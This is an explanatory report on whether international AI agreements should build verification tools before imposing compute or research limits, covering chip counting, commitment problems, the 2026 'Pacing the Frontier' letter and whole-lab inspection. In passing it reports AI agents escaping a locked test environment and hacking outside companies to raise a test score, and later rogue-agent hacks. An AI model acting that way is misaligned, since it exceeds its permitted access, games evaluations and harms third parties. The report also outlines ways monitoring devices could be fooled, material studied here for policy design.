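# Building verification before binding limits in proposed international AI agreements

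## What would be limited, what must be monitored, and why the order matters

Several research groups have drafted international agreements that would restrict how states and companies develop advanced AI. The drafts pair rules, such as a cap on the computation used to train a model, with ways of checking compliance. Rival governments have reason to want the checks as much as the rules. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) point out in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper, that a state that holds back alone may put itself at a strategic disadvantage. But some of the checks depend on equipment and institutions that nobody has built yet, and AI development continues in the meantime. Proposals therefore differ on whether the rules or the checks should come first.

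A binding limit is a mandatory rule that caps a state or company's computing power or scale of training, or restricts the kinds of research it may do. Monitoring means gathering information about what states and companies do with AI hardware and research. Monitoring capacity is the registers, devices, inspectors and institutions used for this work. Verification is the narrower task of checking, by means a rival can trust, whether a party keeps to an agreed rule. An inspector who counts the chips in a data center is monitoring, and the count can be used for verification once there is an agreed rule to compare it with. The interim is the time between the start of monitoring and the start of binding limits, and much of the dispute about order concerns what states would do during it. No binding international limit on AI training exists as of December 2026.

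### What an agreement could limit

The most common candidate for a limit is training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations that a developer's chips perform to produce a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) provides a full draft agreement written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants states to halt work toward AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. The draft prohibits new training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs are unrestricted. Further training of an existing model is capped at 10²³ FLOP.

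An agreement could also limit the chips themselves. Scher and colleagues count chips in H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing power of one Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip. Their draft bans any concentration of more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect organizations much smaller than the big AI companies, such as a well-funded university laboratory.

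An agreement could also limit research, which is the most contentious of the three options. The same draft forbids work on algorithms that would bring superintelligence closer, along with work that would make the agreement harder to verify. Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but they include it because better algorithms let a developer get more capability out of the same number of operations, so a cap on compute alone would not fully limit capability.

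Some proposals base limits on what a model can do. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* discusses controlling when AI above a specified capability level appears in a given jurisdiction. Baker and colleagues give the example of a rule that developers may deploy a powerful model widely only after tests show that its risks to international security are manageable. Such rules target the danger more directly than compute limits do, but they are harder to apply in advance. A regulator can calculate the compute of a planned run, but nobody can reliably predict which dangerous abilities the finished model will have.

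### Why chips are the usual thing to count

Capable AI comes from algorithms, data and computing power. Algorithms and data are easy to copy and hard to see, while the chips that supply computing power are physical objects that draw a great deal of electricity. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief by a group of independent scientists, gives five reasons for building verification on computing power: it is necessary, detectable, excludable, quantifiable and concentrated. "Excludable" means that a supplier can withhold it. "Concentrated" means that the supply chain is unusually narrow, with one company, TSMC, making roughly 90% of the most advanced AI chips.

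Research is harder to monitor than chips. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for the work they want to restrict, and they would rely on interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence agencies to learn what those people are doing. These methods may detect a large project, but their results would be much less definite than a count of chips.

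Even so, knowing where the chips are is only part of verification. Baker and colleagues divide verification into two broad tasks. Inspectors must confirm, first, that declared uses of large-scale computing power obey the rules and, second, that there are no undeclared uses, whether in known data centers or hidden ones. A chip registry, which records who holds which AI chips and where, helps mainly with the second. It cannot show whether a registered chip is training a new model or answering customers' questions with an old one. Ownership can also mislead, since a developer in one country can rent capacity in another, as the UN Scientific Advisory Board notes.

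### The arithmetic of training compute

Training compute is the product of three numbers:

training compute = number of chips × useful operations per second per chip × seconds of training

An H100's rated speed is 989 trillion operations per second, or about 10¹⁵, in the 16-bit format that Scher and colleagues use for counting. At that speed, a developer with 10,000 H100-equivalents could perform about 10¹⁹ operations per second and reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about 100,000 seconds, or 1.2 days. Real training runs are slower because chips spend part of the time waiting for data or for one another. At half the rated speed, the same cluster would need about 2.3 days.

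The formula also explains the limit of 16 chips. Sixteen H100s at full rated speed would take about two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, so a group that stayed under the cluster limit would be very unlikely to exceed the training limit by accident, or to exceed it quickly even if it tried. The same chips would pass the lower threshold of 10²² FLOP in about a week.

How demanding the monitoring must be depends heavily on where negotiators set the limit. Baker and colleagues focus on uses of thousands of chips for several months. Ten thousand chips running at full speed for 90 days perform nearly 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, almost eighty times the prohibition threshold in the draft by Scher and colleagues. Inspectors have weeks to notice a run of that length. If the limit is 10²⁴ FLOP, a large data center can cross it over a weekend, and an annual visit would be nearly useless. States that build monitoring capacity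 before they know roughly where the limit will be therefore risk building the wrong kind.

A fixed compute limit also becomes less useful over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the operations needed to reach a given level of capability fall by a factor of three each year. If that rate held through a three-year interim, a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP at the end would match one that took 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP at the start. The size of the chip cluster that needs monitoring would shrink by the same factor, from 16 H100-equivalents to fewer than one. Progress is also uneven. By one estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the required operations about sevenfold on its own. Delay therefore makes monitoring harder, but the drafters' remedy, the ban on research, is the hardest part of their agreement to check.

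### The commitment problem

One obstacle to any agreement is uncertainty about whether the other side is complying. When asked whether the United States would pause frontier AI development if the risks became intolerable, Vice President JD Vance said he did not know, because China might not pause as well. AI Frontiers' *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies* quotes his answer as an example of the "assurance dilemma". Good verification would greatly reduce this problem.

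A second obstacle remains even when each side can see everything the other does. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asked why states fight when war is costly and some settlement should always leave both sides better off. Part of his answer is the commitment problem, in which both sides would gain from a deal but one or both cannot credibly promise to keep it later. For example, a state whose power is growing would like to assure its neighbor that it will not use its future strength to demand more. But once it is strong, it will have every incentive to do so, and there is no court or police force above states to stop it. The neighbor foresees this and may prefer to fight while it still has a good chance of winning. This can happen even if neither side is greedy or mistaken about the other.

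Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, worked out how large a shift in power it takes. Let *p* be the rising state's present chance of winning a war, Δ the amount by which that chance is about to grow, and *d* the share of the disputed prize that war would destroy. By fighting now, the declining state can expect (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*) of the prize. If it waits, it must concede what its stronger rival could then win by force, (*p* + Δ)(1 − *d*), and it keeps the rest. When states care enough about the future, fighting now is the better choice if

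Δ(1 − *d*) > *d*.

Agreements break down when power is expected to shift rapidly and by a large amount relative to the damage war would do. If war would destroy a fifth of the prize, an expected shift of more than 25 percentage points is enough to break the deal, but if war would destroy half, no shift is large enough.

Fearon and Powell also discuss bargains over things that are sources of power. In 1939 the Soviet Union demanded some tiny islands from Finland. The Finns refused, Fearon writes, largely because they could not trust Stalin not to use the advantage to press for more, and a war followed that both sides wanted to avoid. In later work from 1996, which Powell describes, Fearon showed that two sides can keep bargaining without a fight if each concession changes their odds of winning a war only slightly. Powell's own analysis shows that bargaining can collapse when a single concession,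 such as a mountain pass, shifts those odds sharply.

Computing power is more like the islands than an ordinary trade good. If one state caps its training runs this year in return for a rival's promise to do so in two years, the rival can spend those two years training larger models. When its turn came, the rival would be stronger and have less to gain from the cap, and the first state would have less to offer it or threaten it with. This could happen even if the rival promised sincerely and inspectors watched every one of its chips throughout. The first state can foresee this, so it has a reason to refuse at the outset.

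These models fit AI imperfectly because they treat war as the alternative to a deal, while for AI the alternative is usually a continued race, and governments disagree about how bad that would be. By Powell's logic, the more harmful leaders expect the race to be, the larger the shift in power they will accept for the sake of an agreement. Much also depends on whether AI progress increases national power smoothly or in jumps. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay that applies Fearon's argument to superintelligence, treats a jump as a serious possibility and argues that there is a significant risk of pre-emptive war as one state gets close.

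Still, Fearon notes that a rising state can sometimes reassure its neighbors by giving up or limiting the sources of its new strength. Chips are a source that outsiders can count, which is one more reason drafters keep focusing on them.

### Four possible orders

States could set no limits and build no shared monitoring, which is roughly the present situation. President Donald Trump rejected global regulation of AI in November 2026, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). The state or company ahead in AI capability would fear that rushing to protect a narrow lead would produce a system nobody can control. Those behind would fear that coming second could mean annihilation in a war against an opponent with unassailable, AI-powered military dominance, as Goldstein and Salib describe in a commentary on the US–China race.

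If limits come first, they bind at once and monitoring improves afterwards. The leader would fear stopping while a rival carries on unseen, and its lead is small. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States alone paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. The laggard would fear being held in second place, because the leader would keep its existing models and know-how. Supporters of this order think the period of weak monitoring can be short. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes that inspectors could start visiting data centers and counting chips immediately if governments let them in.

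States could also phase in limits and monitoring together, with each new check allowing a somewhat tighter limit. Fearon's result on small concessions gives this order some theoretical support, as long as no single step changes the balance of power abruptly. The leading state would fear that its rival will accept the early concessions and then stall. A state that is behind would fear that the early steps will mostly require disclosure, and that it will lose the protection of secrecy before the leader has given up anything.

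Monitoring first means that states build and test the registers, devices and inspectorates while development continues without a cap. The leader worries that the location and size of its data centers could reveal other strategic secrets, and that rivals will use the interim to catch up. The laggard fears a commitment problem, because a leader that pulls further ahead during several more years of unrestricted training may no longer see any reason to accept the limit.

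## Building the tools first and deciding on limits later

The best-known case for building monitoring tools before setting limits comes from people whose work those limits would slow. On July 28, 2026, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier", a short statement to the US government. A week earlier, OpenAI had revealed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked at least two outside companies, including the model-hosting company Hugging Face, to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) lists the breach among several disclosures that had been building support for government intervention.

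### What the signers asked for

thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, a newsletter post, reprints the statement in full. The signers write that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then advance faster than anyone can understand or control. Society "may need the option to buy time", but each company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and the tools for slowing everyone together do not exist. The signers make one request. They want the US government to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" for pacing "the frontier of automated AI development".

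The signatories do not ask anyone to pause. Their statement contains no compute threshold, date or description of the tools, and it does not specify who would decide when to use them or define "pace". Lauren Deason, a Meta engineer who signed it, commented that the phrase needed much more clarity.

The vagueness helped gather signatures. thezvi argues that people who supported getting ready could sign even if they thought it too early to act or disagreed about how bad the risks are. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signers, said in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) that they wanted to be able to pause later, with a third party's support, rather than pause now.

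*Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) copied the list of signatories on launch day, when there were 1,134, 267 of them anonymous. Of the total, 533 were Anthropic employees, 330 worked at OpenAI, 191 at Google and 62 at Meta. The count reached 1,224 within about a day and later passed 1,300. Signatories were a modest share of staff, about 10% at Anthropic, 3% at OpenAI and 2% at Google DeepMind, according to an early tally, reproduced by thezvi, that took staff numbers from LinkedIn. Employees of SpaceX's AI business, formerly xAI, were conspicuously missing.

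The signers' seniority is more striking than their number. They include Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei and several of the company's co-founders; OpenAI chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and chief research officer Mark Chen; Meta chief scientist Shengjia Zhao; and Google DeepMind chief strategy officer Jasjeet Sekhon. Because they help decide how fast their companies move, their support is more informative than an outsider's, but critics can also argue that they could slow down without Washington's help.

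OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement as companies. OpenAI wrote that AI development may at some point accelerate so much that the world will need to pace it, and that the company hoped to contribute to work led by the US government. According to Axios, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told reporters that the company had helped shape the wording. Meta's chief scientist signed the statement, but The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reports that its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said the same day that tightly controlling AI would be "abandoning our values".

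The Decoder noted that signers also disagreed in the comments they left. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic did not think the current pace was dangerous yet. Micah Carroll of OpenAI wrote that the world might soon want an internationally coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban. Francesca Surraco of Anthropic wanted binding oversight immediately, while Joshua Achiam of OpenAI was unsure that automated AI research was the right thing to pace. The statement is therefore good evidence of support for building tools but weak evidence of support for any particular limit.

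### Anthropic's conditions for slowing down

Anthropic had called on June 4 for an option to slow down AI development. Its *When AI builds itself* is mainly about recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and trains its own successor without human help. Anthropic did not think this had happened, but its model Claude had written more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. Claude was also getting better at choosing the next step in a research project. Anthropic wrote that if the trend continued, it would be good for the world to be able to slow or temporarily pause frontier development, meaning work on the most capable models.

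The company then said it expected to slow down or pause if systems existed that let developers check one another, and if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. For this to work, several well-resourced laboratories in several countries would have to stop under the same conditions, and each would have to be able to confirm that the others had stopped. The parties would also have to agree on what triggers a pause, what lifts it and who adjudicates.

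Fudan University, in a commentary on the proposal, interprets these conditions as requiring both the United States and China to take part. The Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, called the proposal "an extremely complex process of AI arms control". Anthropic concedes that it would be difficult, because training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos and a developer that secretly continues while others pause could take the lead. The inspection arrangements for earlier arms treaties took decades to build, and Anthropic does not think the world has that long. This is a reason to start building the tools at once, but it also makes it doubtful that they would be ready in time.

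Amodei has since gone further than either text. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, argued that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models, and offered a plan with three parts:

- Each frontier company gives outside evaluators ongoing access like that of an employee, so that they can check safety commitments, report incidents and examine the training process as well as the finished model.
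- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law makes such agreements difficult.
- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Amodei calls the evaluators the key step for verifying any commitment to pace, and compares them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Anthropic committed to admitting them without waiting for its competitors. Such evaluators could learn things that counting chips would not reveal, such as how much of the research is done by AI systems. But they work where a company invites them in, so they would not find a hidden project in another country.

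The essay also answers the common question of what anyone would do with the extra time from a slowdown. Amodei thought the pause proposed in 2023 made little sense because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much from them about deception or loss of control. Today's models misbehave in ways researchers can study, and Amodei believes an extra year or two of this work could greatly reduce the risk.

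Amodei supports slowing AI development but not stopping it unconditionally. In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states must not be allowed to build AI first. It also proposed legislation including speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. In December, *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* (Betz, 2026) reported that Amodei would support a pause only as part of a verifiable global freeze that included China. These positions are compatible if Amodei thinks nobody can currently meet that condition. Amodei is only a partial example of the monitoring-first view, because the September plan would let democratic countries adopt limits before anyone can verify a global deal, and Amodei writes that the steps need not be taken strictly in order.

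### Why an unused option can be worth its cost

The argument for building the tools first is that they are worth having even if limits are never needed. Dawn Song, a vice president of AI research at Meta, wrote in a comment on the statement that deliberate pacing is a heavy-handed measure the world may never need, but that if the need arises, nobody can safely invent the tools during a crisis.

A simple calculation shows when this reasoning works. Let *q* be the probability that AI progress will turn out to need slowing, *H* the harm that a timely limit would then prevent, and *B* the benefits lost by having a limit. Let *c* be the cost of building the tools, and *r* the probability that, when the need appears, the tools work and governments agree to use them. Then

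value of a limit now = *qH* − *B*

value of building the tools first = *qr*(*H* − *B*) − *c*

A limit imposed now costs *B* whether or not it proves necessary. Building the tools costs *c* for certain, but governments then pay *B* only if they have to use the tools. Suppose *q* is 10%, *r* is 50% and the tools cost a twentieth as much as the limit. The tools are then worth building if the harm is more than twice the cost of the limit, and an immediate limit is worthwhile only if the harm is more than ten times that cost. Someone who puts the harm at five times the cost of the limit should therefore support building the tools and oppose an immediate limit.

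Under the same numbers, people with very different fears can support the same preparation. Someone who puts the harm at a hundred times the cost would prefer a limit now, but would still choose the tools over doing nothing. The signers' range of opinion fits this pattern, as does Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*. The post's contributors are not certain that the benefits of pacing outweigh its downsides, but they support preparation because their preferred way of pacing would be impossible without it. To limit the damage if they are wrong, they would target only development activities that could lead to serious and irreversible harm.

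The result depends heavily on *r*, the chance that the tools are ready and governments use them. If *r* falls from 50% to 5%, the tools are worth building only when the harm exceeds eleven times the cost of the limit. At that level of harm an immediate limit is already worthwhile, so nobody has a reason to support the tools and oppose the limit. The formula favors immediate limits by assuming that they work without good verification, and it favors the tools by ignoring harm done in the interim. Much of the dispute over whether to build the tools or set limits first is about these quantities. How long the tools take to build and whether governments would use them matter more than whether an option is valuable in principle.

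Preparation also requires each side to give up less. A state that helps design an inspection method gives up money and some secrecy but can still walk away, whereas a state that stops training large models may be unable to recover the lost capability if its rival cheats. The Institute for Progress, a US think tank, recommends that Washington use its existing AI dialogue with Beijing to write joint guidelines on rapid capability growth and to prepare verification measures. Pilot projects could begin with little at stake. According to thezvi, Dean Ball, head of strategic futures at OpenAI, suggests that the United States and China would be enough to start with.

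Verification tools also make new kinds of promises possible. The situation Axios describes is a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone may be safer if all slow down, but any laboratory or country that slows down alone risks losing to those that continue. "I will slow down if you do" is an empty promise if neither side can tell whether the other has slowed down. Verification lets them check, although it does not remove the incentive to break the promise.

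Some signers thought a public statement would help even before any device existed. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote that the statement helps establish common knowledge, meaning everyone knows that the others also see a possible need to coordinate. He wanted companies to start designing the mechanisms before the government gets involved.

Building an option can also do harm, because someone may use it badly. Luke Drago, also of Thinking Machines, warned that many proposals for a slowdown would put control of AI in a few hands. Brandon Houghton of OpenAI worried that rules covering only public models would push the most advanced capabilities into private systems that few people could examine. Both signed anyway. Drago saw the danger as a reason to start early, since a mechanism invented in a crisis is likely to be bad.

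### The "off switch"

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had proposed a more ambitious version in 2025. They compared four ways in which governments might respond to advanced AI:

- States build the technical, legal and institutional infrastructure to restrict dangerous AI development and deployment internationally, which the researchers call an Off Switch. This leads at some later point to a coordinated Halt on frontier AI activities.
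- The US government races to build advanced AI in a national project and to gain unilateral control over its development worldwide.
- Governments intervene lightly, much as they do today.
- Countries use sabotage and deterrence to slow one another down.

The researchers favored the Off Switch, which follows the same sequence that the "Pacing the Frontier" signers support, with infrastructure first and restrictions later. The signers want to be able to slow down if necessary, while the institute's researchers expect that the world will need to halt and want the infrastructure because a halt is impractical without it. In terms of the calculation above, they put *q* and *H* so high that the only good reason to wait is that the means of enforcement do not exist yet. The institute's later draft treaty accordingly includes a specific ceiling on training compute.

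This difference explains the institute's lukewarm response to the signers. In a line-by-line critique, much of which thezvi reproduces, Nate Soares of the institute welcomed the statement and praised its directness about automated AI research. But he called it "softpedaling", since some experts put the chance that AI destroys civilization above 90%, and engineers who thought a bridge was that likely to collapse would close it. Soares would have written that society may need the option to stop before automated AI research accelerates out of control. thezvi also preferred that wording but thought many people would not have signed a statement with the word "stop" in it.

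Soares has a point about what the softer word "pacing" conceals, since a tool for slowing training by a third might be very different from one for stopping it. A modest slowdown could tolerate some cheating, while a halt might fail if one sizable hidden project continued. If governments fund tools for "pacing" without deciding which they mean, they could end up with equipment that is good enough for a modest slowdown but useless for a halt.

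### Endorsing tools in place of restraint

Supporting future tools requires very little of a company today, and critics suspect that this is why companies do it. Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive quoted by The Next Web, wrote, "It is their company. They could just stop." In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Dave Karpf (2026) made a related complaint about Amodei's September essay. He agreed that commercial racing is dangerous but asked why the industry should be allowed to police itself when Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public.

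The timing of the June proposal added to the suspicion. Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) points out that Anthropic published it days after filing confidentially for its stock market listing. Critics had long accused the company of "doom marketing", or advertising its products by calling them dangerous. The analyst Rob Enderle told SiliconANGLE (2026) that the proposal was more about strategic marketing than about reining in AI developers. Others see an attempt to burden smaller competitors with rules that incumbents can afford. According to Fortune (2026), Amodei answers that charge by saying Anthropic tries hard to make proposals that slow down the frontier companies themselves.

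The entrepreneur Jeremy Howard, who does not want a slowdown, proposed a way to test the sincerity of those who say they do, and it needs no new tools. In a post that Willison (2026) reproduces, Howard suggested that the laboratory with the top-ranked model should agree not to use it for frontier AI research, while giving everyone else access to it. This would not stop the frontier from advancing, since a competitor could use the model to build a better one, but a leading company could make the concession by itself.

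The signers reply that stopping alone would achieve little. Anthropic acknowledges that one laboratory could pause immediately, but argues that this would only change which one leads. Saul Reynolds-Haertle, an Anthropic engineer, wrote in a comment that akrolsmir copied: "We can't do this unless everyone does." Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, warns that US antitrust law might prevent competitors from agreeing to a joint pause. This risk gives the companies a reason other than delay to involve the government.

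In *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'*, Robert O'Callahan (2026), a Google engineer who signed, wrote that the signers he knew were sincere, and that critics may find ulterior motives easier to accept than the possibility that the people building AI are frightened of it. He also responded to the economist Christian Catalini, who had asked why China would wait if American laboratories paced themselves. O'Callahan argued that controlling AI is in China's interest too, and that both sides would need verification before they could trust a deal. He added that leading Chinese companies publish their models' weights, the numerical parameters needed to run them, so outsiders would notice if they stopped publishing. However, outsiders might not notice if a Chinese company kept releasing one model while training a stronger one in secret.

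The reply is a good defense against the demand that one company stop completely, but a weaker one against demands for smaller sacrifices, because the companies have shown that they can make some. OpenAI paused parts of its frontier development after the Hugging Face breach, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). In September Pachocki wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". That month, in a letter from the New York State Assembly (2026), the lead sponsors of three state AI safety laws urged the laboratories to coordinate on pacing themselves.

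Sincerity is hard to judge from a signature, but some commitments would be hard to fake. A company could publish the conditions under which it would slow down, fund verification research, or let inspectors test their methods in its data centers, all without waiting for a competitor to act first. Anthropic's embedded evaluators are a step in this direction. Its June promise is much less definite, because the company wrote only that it "expects" it would slow down and did not say what would trigger a slowdown.

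## Setting limits now and checking them with human inspectors

Some supporters of limits dispute that the tools for checking them are missing. In *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, Choussat and Khoja (2026) argue that the United States and China could verify a slowdown with existing methods. Both work at the Center for AI Safety, a US nonprofit. Their essay appeared eight days after the employees' statement.

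Choussat and Khoja argue that governments do not need monitoring devices that confirm compliance and reveal nothing else. If each side lets the other's inspectors see nearly everything, the equipment does not have to hide anything. The usual argument for waiting is that governments would refuse any monitoring that exposed trade secrets, so limits must wait for years of research into devices that protect them. Choussat and Khoja agree that the devices engineers could build soon are not good enough, because a determined government could extract a chip's secret keys, fake the workloads that a device reports, or flip individual bits with a laser.

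### Whole-lab inspection

Choussat and Khoja propose whole-lab inspection, in which the United States and China would each place inspectors inside the other's leading AI companies. The inspectors would have broad physical access to offices and data centers, and could read, but not alter, company messages, work logs, code and records of what the chips are doing. Choussat and Khoja compare this to what a company's chief information security officer can see, except that the inspectors would have no power to run anything. Inspectors could also question employees and examine equipment by hand.

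AI companies already keep most of the records inspectors would need. According to the essay, most of them record employees' screens and keystrokes, and they save logs of experiments and computing jobs to keep track of their chips. Giving inspectors access might therefore take little more than read-only accounts. Inspectors could not read so much material, so AI agents would help search it for possible violations. The agents could be the company's own or outside ones that the inspectors trust. Outside agents seem safer, since a company that meant to cheat could tamper with its own.

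This access would let inspectors check whether companies follow detailed limits on research. Choussat and Khoja worry most about recursive self-improvement that moves too fast for people to supervise. To prevent this, inspectors would first check whether the computing jobs that use the most chips are research into more capable models. They could also limit how long agents work without a human, track how much computing power a company uses to run models internally, and stop AI systems from starting training runs or approving releases.

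A second set of rules would cover post-training, which improves a model's skills after its first and usually largest round of training. Inspectors could measure how much post-training improved a model and block its release if it improved too much. Because they could read the training data, they could allow training for safety or medicine while forbidding training that broadens a model's abilities. They could also confirm that engineers had converted a data center to inference only, so that it could run finished models for users but not train new ones from scratch.

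Whether a data center can train models depends on its equipment, but inspectors would have to use judgment to decide whether a computing job counts as forbidden research. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects most research to mix safety with capabilities, and two governments that distrust each other could easily disagree about how to classify it.

Choussat and Khoja think joint inspection might be enough for many years of delay, during which both countries could develop better tools. Their plan would therefore do the engineering work during the period of weak monitoring, while others want to finish that work before any limit begins.

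### Searching for hidden projects

To find secret projects elsewhere, Choussat and Khoja would make the leading chip producers hand over detailed records of production and sales. Inspectors would then compare the total with the chips at declared sites:

unexplained chips = chips produced − chips that inspectors can account for

Satellite images and electricity use would provide a further check.

Small errors in the records could still matter. Suppose the world had 10 million H100-equivalents and inspectors could not explain 1% of them. A hidden project running those 100,000 chips at half their rated speed could perform 10²⁴ FLOP, the ceiling in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty, in under six hours. The danger depends on what everyone else is allowed to do. A company free to train on a million chips would have ten times as many as the hidden project. If a limit left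 that company only 5% of its chips for research, the hidden project would have twice as many as the company. Tighter limits therefore need more accurate records, which weakens the claim that existing methods are enough for any limit governments might choose.

### Admitting a rival's inspectors

The plan depends on each government letting the other's inspectors in. A commenter on a LessWrong copy of *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* expected security agencies to resist giving up an advantage in such an important technology. The commenter also argued that inspectors would never see a classified site.

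One reply was that chip factories are very hard to hide, so a rival would know roughly where the computing power was even without knowing what it was used for. Refusing inspectors would then justify coercion. In the reply's analogy to uranium enrichment, if a state turns away inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency, other states apply pressure, up to destroying the plant. The essay also lists milder measures, such as export controls, sabotage of key suppliers, and cyberattacks that corrupt training data.

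This answer makes the proposal much riskier. The United States and China both have nuclear weapons, and each could retaliate against an attack on its data centers. Threats might still deter a refusal, but relying on them could start the kind of conflict the agreement is meant to prevent.

Choussat and Khoja's appeal to shared interests is more persuasive. If advanced AI causes mass unemployment, helps terrorists or produces rogue agents, the United States and China will both suffer wherever the system came from, so each has a reason to want to see what the other is doing. If the United States slowed its own companies and offered mutual inspections, they argue, China would have a strong incentive to accept. They add that American and Soviet inspectors once counted warheads at each other's bases, although such arrangements took decades to build, as Anthropic had warned.

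So far the two governments have agreed to much less. After a summit in September, they announced a channel for handling AI-related incidents and a dialogue on AI in November, according to Wu (2026), in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that their presidents agreed in November that humans should stay in charge of major military decisions involving AI, but neither side explained how this would work. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, expects China to reject any deal that keeps it permanently in second place, and recommends that Washington prepare to threaten trade restrictions to get a mutual deal.

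Even without new devices, inspection needs institutions. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* reports that many Chinese agencies have a stake in AI safety but none has clear authority to evaluate the risks of the most advanced models. It predicts that talks will take at least one to two years and produce several overlapping arrangements instead of a single arms-control treaty. Choussat and Khoja do not specify which agencies would supply the inspectors, how many inspectors would be needed, or who would settle disputes.

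### How much secrecy is left to lose

Governments might also refuse inspections because inspectors would learn how to build better models. Choussat and Khoja reply that these secrets are already poorly protected. Researchers change employers, publish their work and discuss breakthroughs on company-wide chat. Foreign governments can bribe or coerce insiders, break into networks, or plant spyware in hardware before it arrives. If one country raced ahead, its rival would soon learn its methods and catch up, so the leading country would lose little by allowing inspections.

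Some evidence supports this. In written testimony to a US House committee in April 2026, Yusuf Mahmood noted that all the major US AI companies had accused Chinese firms of "distillation attacks". In such an attack, a developer opens fraudulent accounts, sends huge numbers of questions to a rival's model and trains its own model on the answers. The AI Futures Project also judges that US companies are far from able to keep out a foreign government.

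Still, distillation copies what a model can do without revealing the code and experiments behind it. An inspector who could read every message and repository would learn much more, and continuously. The argument also becomes weaker if security improves. A slowdown would give companies time to protect their secrets, but foreign inspectors would undo much of that protection.

The loss would matter less while both sides kept to the limits, since neither could fully use what it had learned, but it would matter a great deal if the agreement collapsed. The AI Futures Project accepts this risk. In an international deal, it would go further and make all AI research public, so that violations are easier to spot and companies have less reason to pursue forbidden work. It is less keen on the United States doing this alone.

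Other researchers would rather reveal as little as possible. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, a commentary from Tsinghua University in Beijing, Dong notes that modern cryptography can prove to an outsider that something happened without revealing a model's weights or data. If Chinese officials share that preference, they may find whole-lab inspection harder to accept than a more complicated system that reveals less.

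### Is political will all that is missing?

Choussat and Khoja conclude that a global slowdown is only a question of political will, and that fear of a shared disaster could supply it quickly. Events in 2026 show that companies and governments can act fast without new monitoring devices. Anthropic, like OpenAI before it, halted part of its training after hacks by rogue AI agents (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*). On September 12, the four biggest laboratories endorsed slower development within nine hours (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). The Trump administration publicly opposed heavy regulation, but cybersecurity concerns pushed it to improvise controls that summer, first on Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models and then on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 (Axios, 2026, *Behind the Curtain*).

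But all of them took place in one country, and nobody had to persuade a rival. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) reports how Anthropic's Dario Amodei ranks possible international agreements from easiest to hardest: a ban on narrow, obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons; joint testing of models before release; a speed limit on AI that improves itself; and a full slowdown or pause. Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute told Huamani and Chan that a slowdown was possible in theory but that the coordination it required was "highly unrealistic" in the current state of the world.

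Political will also depends partly on technology. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) argues that nations may be much more likely to agree to rules they can reliably verify. Whole-lab inspection requires a government to let foreign officials read its companies' messages. A sealed device that reports only how much training took place would reveal far less, so a government might accept it at a much lower level of alarm. Choussat and Khoja are probably right that inspectors could check many useful limits today if both governments were frightened enough. However, they might become that frightened only after a disaster, and better tools could make agreement possible sooner.

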